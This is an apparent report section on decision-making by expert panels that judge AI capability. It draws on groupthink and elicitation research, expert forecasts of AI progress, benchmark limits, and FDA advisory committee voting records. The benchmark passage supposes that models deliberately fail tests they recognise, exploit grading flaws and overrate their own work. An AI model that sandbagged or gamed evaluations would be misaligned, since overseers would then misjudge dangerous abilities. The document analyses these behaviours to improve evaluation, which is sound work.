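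Janis chose the cases and knew how they had ended, which weakens this evidence. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he apparently considered experiments rather sterile and artificial. Others have since tested the theory on the same cases. Esser reports that Tetlock analysed the leaders' public statements in 1979 and found that, in the groupthink cases, leaders talked about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more, as the theory predicts, but didn't disparage their opponents more. In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with descriptions of an ideal groupthink case and an ideal careful one. Their results agreed with Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Flaws in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, but cohesion and a stressful situation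 were not.

Esser and Lindoerfer studied a decision closer to an AI panel's, in which managers and engineers had to judge whether it was safe to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They found 88 statements in the official accident report that were relevant to groupthink, and twice as many were evidence for it as against it. The proportion that were evidence for it rose during the last day before the launch. This fits the theory, but investigators who know that a shuttle exploded are likely to look harder for bad decisions than for good ones.

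Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, but they have given groupthink theory little support. In the eleven that Esser reviewed, cohesion had little or no effect. Several found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. A defender of Janis can reply that a few minutes of shared labels and compliments don't create the loyalty of a president's inner circle. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies over that period. Few of the experiments had found that groupthink conditions produced worse decisions, and no research had confirmed the theory's whole causal chain. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

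The best-supported part of groupthink theory is its claim about leaders. Groups whose leaders pushed for an answer generally used less information and considered fewer solutions. In a 1985 experiment by Leana, groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private. Some evidence also suggests that a methodical procedure protects a group. One study of a jury found most of the conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms, and attributed this to the jurors' orderly way of working. Accountability may help too. In one experiment, groups whose members expected to answer for the decision shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks, though a second experiment found this only among men.

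Long friendship among the members of an AI panel is therefore not an obvious danger. A chair who opens the meeting by announcing that the model is safe is a better-documented risk. Private votes would expose only some of the resulting false agreement. McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989 and concluded that in two of six groupthink decisions, advisers had gone along in public without being persuaded. In the other four, they had come to share the group's view, so a secret ballot would have shown the same result.

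### Estimating alone, then talking

The Delphi method is meant to give experts the information a discussion provides without the social pressure. They give anonymous estimates, so nobody knows which came from the most senior member. They then see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

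Delphi has a weakness when different experts know different facts. An expert who sees that the median estimate is 20% learns what the others think but not why, and she may move towards them just because they outnumber her. Some versions ask for written reasons, which helps only if experts write down the facts they alone know.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") puts a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In the version Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, a diverse group of experts first studies the problem separately, and each member gives an anonymous estimate. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards, each member makes a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach agreement.

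Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used the IDEA protocol to forecast geopolitical events and found that it performed well. Discussion may make members' errors more alike, but *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports, also from geopolitical forecasts, that the loss of independence was fairly small and that better group accuracy made up for it. This fits the estimate from FDA committees that cutting deliberation makes recommendations less accurate. However, people who forecast world events can mostly read the same news, so the protocol still needs a test on questions where each expert holds confidential evidence, as members of an AI panel might.

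### Giving better experts more weight

Delphi and the basic form of IDEA weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If her ranges contain 18 of 20 true values, she is well calibrated, but if they contain only 10, she is overconfident.

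Anyone can be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her narrowness score, or zero if her calibration is too poor. Climate scientists have used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and narrowness. The gain came from narrower ranges, but equal weights did better on calibration alone. A panel on dangerous capabilities may prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it. Cooke was also testing his own method, though the rule was fixed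 in advance and he couldn't change the answers.

To use the method, an AI panel would need questions that resemble the one it can't answer. It could ask members to predict the results of an unpublished trial that measured how much an earlier model helped novices in a laboratory. Members who predict those results well are probably worth listening to about the next model, but that model may have abilities the earlier trial didn't test.

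### Real and assigned dissenters

Most of Asch's subjects stopped going along with the majority when they had one ally. A panel might therefore appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whatever she believes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues have compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others also preferred a low amount. In some groups, a fourth person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in participants' responses had to come from what they believed about the dissenter.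 When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, the devil's advocate had mainly led them to think of more support for their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion matched the role, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion the group didn't know. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions they produced, groups with a genuine dissenter did better than groups with any of the three.

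Assigned dissent may still have some value. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but based their plans on better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which members argue for opposing plans. Because the study compared two kinds of staged dissent, it can't show that either is better than none. These experiments also measured thoughts, solutions and assumptions, so they don't show how much more often a group with a dissenter reaches the right answer.

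In Asch's experiments, subjects conformed more after an ally went over to the majority. A devil's advocate may have the same effect on a panel if she argues that the model is dangerous and then votes "not reached" with everyone else, because members who shared her doubts will have seen her change sides.

### From students to expert panels

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Only 15 of Bond and Smith's 133 experiments clearly used anyone else. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between students and other people, which is mildly reassuring, but none of their subjects had years of their own work on the question to defend. The studies Colson and Cooke examined are an exception, because they used professionals working in their own fields.

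Subjects in the line-length experiments also did not have their careers at stake. Franzen and Mader's subjects made about a quarter fewer errors when paid one franc per correct answer, so higher stakes might make experts more independent. On a real panel, however, a member who dissents may lose a research grant, a future job or access to the company's next model. The experiment paid subjects only for accuracy, so it did not test how people behave when an accurate answer could harm them.

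The hidden-profile results need particular care when applied to expert panels. Stasser and Titus took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to work from memory, whereas an expert panel can consult its documents as it talks. They also divided the facts among the students in a way that would mislead nearly all of them. The figure from the later meta-analysis measures how badly groups do on such problems, but nobody knows how often real panels face them.

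Experimenters can score a group because they have a standard for the right answer. Asch could measure the lines, and Stasser and Titus counted each candidate's good points. Forecasters of world events eventually find out what happened. An AI panel often won't, so it could use one of these remedies for years without learning whether its judgments had improved.

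## Tests of how well experts judge AI capability

Researchers have tested experts on judgments similar to those an AI panel has to make. They asked how much AI would speed up a job, or when models would reach a certain score, and compared the answers with what happened. The experts were often badly wrong, though not always in the same direction.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 real tasks on large projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

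Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts overestimated AI by even more, although they could earn money for accuracy. The 54 machine-learning experts predicted a 38% cut, and the 34 economists, despite their quite different training, predicted 39%.

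The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they couldn't tell whether AI was helping. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. Some said that working this way took less effort, which may have made it seem quicker. Anthropic collected similar impressions when it surveyed 16 of its staff on whether a model could do a junior researcher's job.

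Developers in the trial had just spent many hours using AI, and they thought it had helped them when it hadn't. The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, because these developers used tools from early 2025, knew their projects unusually well and had to meet high standards. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time.

### A comparison that stopped working

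In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

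The trial therefore tended to miss the cases in which AI helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. METR thinks AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It gets harder to find people who will work without AI for comparison as AI becomes more useful.

Researchers can use indirect measures instead, but these also depend on opinion. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. This may overstate the gain, because developers with AI in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected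 work but took longer to finish. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

### Biologists who expected more time

In biology, experts instead underestimated how soon AI would match human specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Most participants in both groups predicted that AI would first match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong, after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

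The median expert in the same group put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI met that condition years earlier than forecast, so by the experts' own figures, an official who had read only the baseline estimate would have underestimated the risk fivefold.

Fixing an experiment on paper is easier than doing it at a laboratory bench. Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that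 the models had helped less than they feared. A panel on biological weapons needs virologists to explain what a novice would find difficult, but virologists may not be the best people to estimate how much AI helps.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Larger groups have since made forecasts that can be checked. The research group Epoch AI helped analyse a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Many of them were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one from April and May 2026.

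| Forecasters | What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 421 | Score on hard maths problems | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Survey of 421 | Score on fixing software problems | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Survey of 421 | Score on cybersecurity tasks | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | Score on hard programming problems | 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey | Too slow |
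| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Longest software tasks done with 80% success | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Probably too slow |

The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the panel's results pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a model reached 33% by solving five. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The test's questions change over time, so even the outcome used to grade the experts is less reliable than it seems.

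Experts were furthest off on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given AI about a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030.

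Some of that caution came from the wording of the panel's question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. His 2027 forecast can still be right, even though OpenAI published its computer-checked solution in 2026. A safety panel's forecast could also be correct but useless if its threshold depended on official confirmation.

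The 421 forecasters also predicted a threshold decision, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025. OpenAI did raise it. Many of the forecasters had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. OpenAI's decision was a company's judgment, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement would be that the forecasters were wrong about the models.

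Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd finds that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, while AI experts underestimated progress and superforecasters underestimated it even more. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters had also underestimated AI more than other participants in a 2022 tournament. This makes it harder to choose a panel, since company leaders, who have the most to gain from optimism about AI, came fairly close, perhaps because they see models before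 the public does.

Experts have underestimated AI's test scores, but their errors about its practical usefulness have gone in both directions. They have sometimes overestimated it, yet the 421 forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. A panel therefore can't correct its members' estimates by moving them all in one direction.

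### How far to trust a score

Scores avoid some of these errors but have their own, such as saturation. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a large set, then fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the set is saturated, and METR can't tell where the model's success rate starts to fall. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

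*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had the same problem with tasks that a model must do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved so many of them that its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes that the researchers had earlier forecast for 2028, so the test could show that their forecast was too low, but not by how much.

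A low score is harder to interpret if the model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. Suppose a panel starts at even odds that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability fails the test 10% of the time, and one without it fails 90% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 10%. But if a capable model has a one-in-three chance of recognising the test and failing on purpose, a failure lowers the probability only to 31%. A panel that considers a missed crossing three times as bad as a false alarm should stop at any probability above 25%, so allowing for deliberate failure changes its decision from continuing to stopping. Models can also raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, which is why METR has people check suspicious runs.

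The questions can also be faulty. Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October and verified one but found three flawed, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It could not judge another four because too little information about them was public.

Even a sound test may measure a model's best performance when the panel needs to know how reliable the model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, they averaged 86%.

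Which figure matters depends on the threshold. Someone who wants to make a weapon may be able to try repeatedly, and a 20% chance of success on each try becomes an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. A model that replaces a researcher has to avoid mistakes for a long time. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and nobody corrects its errors, it completes a 30-step project without a mistake 55% of the time.

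### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI has tried to make expert judgment more disciplined. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against a rubric, using the standards they expect of people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

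*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2's grades averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra's averaged 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A panel that had seen only the index would have considered them equally capable.

Hand-grading also showed that, on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a panel that let them do the grading might have missed these faults.

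The method covers only a few tasks at one organisation, and the graders were judging possible replacements for themselves, which may have made them strict. A model that falls short of an employee's standard may also still be close to a danger line. One that meets 82% of a rubric's requirements could speed up research a great deal if people do the rest. Two Claude models already matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

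### Where opinion and scores fail together

Experts are most useful to a panel when they examine particular pieces of work and say what is missing. Their impressions of how much AI helps and their predictions of when it will gain new abilities deserve much less trust. A high test score is good evidence of ability once someone has ruled out cheating and faulty questions, but a low score may only mean that the model held back. A panel could also have its members privately predict test results before seeing them, as in structured elicitation, to learn whose estimates tend to be too high or too low.

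Comparing experts' opinions of a model with its test scores doesn't show how well they judge capability if they haven't used the model much and base their opinions on its published results. If the model underperformed on the tests, the experts will underestimate it too.

Both are also weak on whether AI has sharply accelerated AI research, which is the criterion for Anthropic's research threshold. The best tests of long software tasks are close to the limit of what they can measure, and staff can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster. A trial could correct their estimates, but it needs people who are willing to work without AI.

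## Voting records of FDA advisory committees

FDA advisory committees consist mostly of specialists, and the products they vote on can be worth billions of dollars. Their records therefore help show whether what psychologists found with students also happens among experts. The FDA changed how its committees vote in 2007, so researchers can compare the same institution under two voting rules.

### From the briefing book to the vote

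The FDA decides many applications without a committee, and convenes one when the evidence is unusually hard to judge or the product is controversial. A committee has about ten standing members, most of them doctors and researchers, who serve four-year terms. The FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs their expertise. Each drug committee also has a voting consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative. Usually between 6 and 18 people vote, and occasionally as many as 30 (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*).

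Before the meeting, the company and the FDA each send the members briefing papers with the trial data and their own analysis. The FDA also writes the questions the committee will vote on. Most meetings last about eight hours. According to the National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, the company typically presents for two hours, FDA scientists for one or two, and members of the public speak for one. That leaves about three hours for the committee's questions, discussion and votes. Researchers quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) found that the public speakers overwhelmingly support approval and that nearly half report a conflict of interest.

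Members answer each question with "yes", "no" or "abstain". *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees* (Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie, 2017) found that the FDA seldom asks directly whether it should approve a product. More often it asks whether the product is safe, or whether it works. Members can't indicate in their votes how sure they are, so one who thinks a drug is 55% likely to be safe enough casts the same vote as one who is certain. In 1992, a committee of the Institute of Medicine considered letting members vote on a scale from one to nine, but rejected the idea as too novel and formalistic. It preferred votes that forced each member to resolve her uncertainty.

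The vote is advisory, and the FDA sometimes decides against it. Chan and Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that the agency followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones. Unanimous committees may have had easier questions, but if the FDA gives unanimity extra weight, it matters whether the members really agreed.

### Herding or honest agreement

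Until 2007, members voted aloud in seating order. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member who had to go first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, all members have voted together, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They state their votes for the record and explain them only after voting. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007) gives the risk of "momentum" as a reason for the change and cites Banerjee's work on herding.

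Chan and Markou found that unanimous votes fell from 45% of questions to 26%. This drop would be expected if members had been copying one another, but it doesn't prove that they were. Members also vote alike when the evidence is clear, and the drugs that reached committees after 2007 may have been harder to judge.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) uses a statistical model of 10,466 votes on 813 questions to separate these explanations. In the model, each question starts with some probability that "yes" is right. Each member has private evidence and a standard of proof, which is how probable "yes" must be before she votes for it. Some members use only their own evidence, while others also learn from the votes they have just heard.

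Each of these factors leaves a different pattern in the votes. If a question favours approval from the start, most members vote "yes" under either voting rule. Members with good evidence tend to agree even when they vote simultaneously and can't copy each other. A cautious member votes "no" more often across many questions. Only herding makes a vote depend on the order of the votes before it, so two "yes" votes can have more influence early in the sequence than at the end, when no one is left to follow them. The votes cast since 2007 show how members behave without herding, which helps to measure the other factors.

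About half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. But only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted differently on her own evidence. With about 13 votes per question, that is roughly one herd vote per question.

The two figures differ so much because earlier votes often agree with a member's own view or are too weak to overturn it. Suppose a member needs a probability of at least 58%, the model's average, to vote "yes". The first voter, who is right 80% of the time, has just voted "yes". If the member put the probability at 40% based on her own evidence, that vote raises it to 73%, and she votes "yes" too. If she put it at 10%, the vote raises it only to 31%, and she still votes "no".

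Even this amount of herding creates a lot of false unanimity. In simulations where "yes" starts with an 80% chance of being right, 43% of sequential votes are unanimous, compared with 29% of simultaneous ones. Most herds reach the right answer, as Newham and Midjord point out, but simultaneous voting does better because it avoids the rare ones that don't. It helps most when members' evidence is weak, which is also when an agency most needs a committee.

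Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% versus 38%). This is awkward because the FDA invites them for their special knowledge. However, by the model's estimates, regular members have the best information on average, so a temporary member who follows them may be acting sensibly.

Occasionally a member admitted to herding. In 2003, a committee voted on whether it could dismiss a side effect of the lung drug Ariflo. Urfalino and Costa report that one member thought everyone should say "no" with reservations, but voted "yes" in order "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

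### Votes that answered another question

The reform also separated members' votes from their spoken comments. When members voted aloud, some answered a different question from the one asked. In February 2005, after the manufacturer had withdrawn Vioxx because of its risks, a committee voted 17–15 that the drug's benefits and risks supported selling it in the United States. By Urfalino and Costa's count, four of the 17 had said something like "yes, but only for children" or "yes, but at a lower dose". Without those four, the vote would have been 13–15.

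This was the only one of the 38 votes examined in which such answers changed the result, because most majorities were large. But close votes are also the ones people argue about afterwards. A panel judging an AI model could have the same problem if some members voted that the model gives novices "meaningful" help but meant that it does so only after someone removes its safeguards.

The reform was not a clean experiment, because the FDA made voting both simultaneous and silent in one step and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at around the same time. It also applied the changes to every committee, so none kept the old rules for comparison.

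### What discussion adds

Chan and Markou read transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and argue that the switch to simultaneous voting changed how members behaved before they voted. They think this mattered more than herding. A member who has to vote at the same time as her colleagues can't wait to hear their votes, so she has to find out what they know during the discussion.

To test this, they measured how widely each discussion ranged. A computer program placed every word at a point in an abstract space, with words of similar meaning close together, and a wider spread of points indicated a more varied discussion. After the reform, the spread increased, members put more of their questions to one another, and the quieter ones spoke more. The wider range of discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect, which includes herding, was not statistically distinguishable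 from zero.

That doesn't rule out herding. The estimate for the remaining effect was nearly as large as the one for discussion, but too uncertain to exclude chance. A wide vocabulary can also mean the committee wandered off the subject. But if discussion did improve in 2007, Newham and Midjord's comparison is less reliable, because the members who voted simultaneously were also better informed. Both studies support simultaneous voting, but they explain its benefits differently.

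Canen and Iaryczower explain the value of discussion differently, using a model of the meetings since 2007 in which members have no private information and learn only from what the company and the FDA say in front of everyone. They scored each part of those statements by how closely its words resembled the ones members later used to justify a "yes" or a "no". Answers to members' questions were more informative than prepared presentations, and less favourable to the product. This helps to explain why their simulations with less time for discussion gave worse recommendations. They also estimate that most committees keep asking questions until nearly everyone is ready to stop, so one doubter can keep the discussion going.

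An AI panel needs people who know different things if its members learn mainly from one another, but if they learn mainly by questioning presenters, it needs the developer's staff in the room and enough time to press them. The FDA's meetings offer both ways of learning, and neither study compares the two.

Researchers disagree on how common unanimity is today. Newham and Midjord found it in 29% of simultaneous votes, close to Chan and Markou's 26%, but Canen and Iaryczower found it in 39%. Part of the gap comes from Canen and Iaryczower's sample, which includes 79 questions from the paediatric committee, where three-quarters of votes were unanimous. They also left out abstentions, whereas Chan and Markou count a vote with a single abstention as divided. Abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4% after the reform, according to Urfalino and Costa, so some of the new disagreement may be indecision.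 Indecision can't explain all of it, because Newham and Midjord counted only "yes" and "no" votes and still found that unanimity fell from 48% to 29%.

### Did the recommendations get better?

Chan and Markou also followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They looked for later signs that the committee had missed a danger, such as a boxed warning, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

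| What happened after approval | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the reform and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter. But problems with newer drugs have had less time to emerge. Once Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. In *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School, Chan calls decisions made by simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective". That claim rests on the withdrawals, and eleven in total are too few to support it.

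### The people who speak last

Speaking order can matter even when panel members vote simultaneously. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee studied a panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005, using only meetings that ended in a divided vote. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to vote in the minority. This was also true at meetings with simultaneous voting, which the panel sometimes used before the reform, though the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.045).

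This result is strange if the main problem is herding, because late voters who copy the others should end up in the majority. The choice of meetings may explain part of it, since Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous votes, which are the result when everyone follows the first speakers. Another possible explanation is that early speakers determine which topics the panel discusses. *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, a thesis on FDA device panels, found that members in the minority tended to ask their questions later, and that later speakers seemed less able to get others to discuss their topics. A member with an unusual concern might then keep her opinion but fail to persuade anyone. If so, simultaneous voting comes too late to help her.

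Late speakers may also differ from early ones in ways unrelated to their seats. Newham and Midjord found no link on drug committees between voting order and members' education or status as regular members, which makes this less likely. But the seating study covers one panel and needs repeating on other committees.

*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) examined 49 meetings held after the reform. Members who spoke more were more likely to abstain or vote against the majority, perhaps because people who disagree have more to explain. Temporary members dissented about as often as the others. These results don't contradict Newham and Midjord's, because members at these meetings couldn't hear one another's votes before casting their own.

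### Why the ballots are not secret

A secret ballot would spare members from worrying about who sees their votes, which a simultaneous open vote does not. The FDA dismissed secret ballots in one sentence of its 2007 guidance, which requires that each expert's opinion be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". Urfalino and Costa found no sign that the agency or its critics had ever seriously considered secret voting, and worked out four reasons why open voting suits both.

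The most interesting reason goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote about secret voting in 1791. Suppose one member depends on a drug company for work running clinical trials and fears losing it if he votes against the company's product. A secret ballot protects him because the company can't punish a vote it can't see. Another member owns shares in the company. She gains from approval whether or not anyone knows how she voted, so secrecy only hides her motive. Urfalino and Costa call her situation collusion. The FDA and its critics treat every financial tie as if it were like hers, and the agency's conflict rules add up the dollars, whether they come from shares or contracts.

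Urfalino and Costa think this is mostly right, because doctors who work closely with a company come to share its outlook. But they have little data on this, and the balance may be different for AI. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test its next model is in the same position as the first member, and a secret ballot might free her to vote "reached".

Their second reason is that a unanimous vote reveals how everyone voted, even when the ballot is secret. In their pre-reform sample, 45% of votes were unanimous, so secrecy would often have failed. This argument is somewhat weaker now that unanimous votes are rarer.

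The other two reasons concern the committees' purpose. The FDA uses them partly to show the public that its decisions are sound, and a secret vote that contradicted an open debate would look suspicious. It also wants to know the reasons for each vote. Before the reform, though, members often gave no reason, or mentioned a single point without saying why it outweighed the rest.

### Money from one company or from several

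The FDA asks members about their financial interests before each meeting and can grant a waiver to someone whose expertise it needs. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) found at least one disclosed conflict at 76% of the product meetings they examined. Most of the sums were modest. For instance, 83% of the disclosed consulting contracts were for $10,000 or less.

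The FDA funded the study, a follow-up to one that Peter Lurie and colleagues published in 2006. Both studies compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, so everyone compared was judging the same product. The table shows how likely members with ties were to vote for the product, relative to members without ties. A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

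| Members with ties to | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The product's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| A competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Members with ties to a competitor were, if anything, more favourable to the product, against the interest of the company that paid them. The FDA took this as evidence that money doesn't bias votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any company may signal sympathy with the industry as a whole. The data fit both readings, so whether they are reassuring depends on whether the concern is bias towards one company or towards the whole industry. The figures for ties to the product's maker are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, partly because the FDA may already have screened out the members with the most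 serious ties.

Lurie and colleagues found that excluding every member with a conflict of interest would not have changed the outcome of any vote. In the larger sample, excluding them would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes, but six of those involved a tie before or after the exclusion. The only full reversal was a 9–6 vote in 2007 in favour of giving the nasal flu vaccine FluMist to young children. Excluding these members usually made the margin less favourable to the product, but this is weak evidence of bias. For example, if two members with conflicts leave a committee that voted 10–0 in favour, the margin drops from ten to eight even though everyone agreed.

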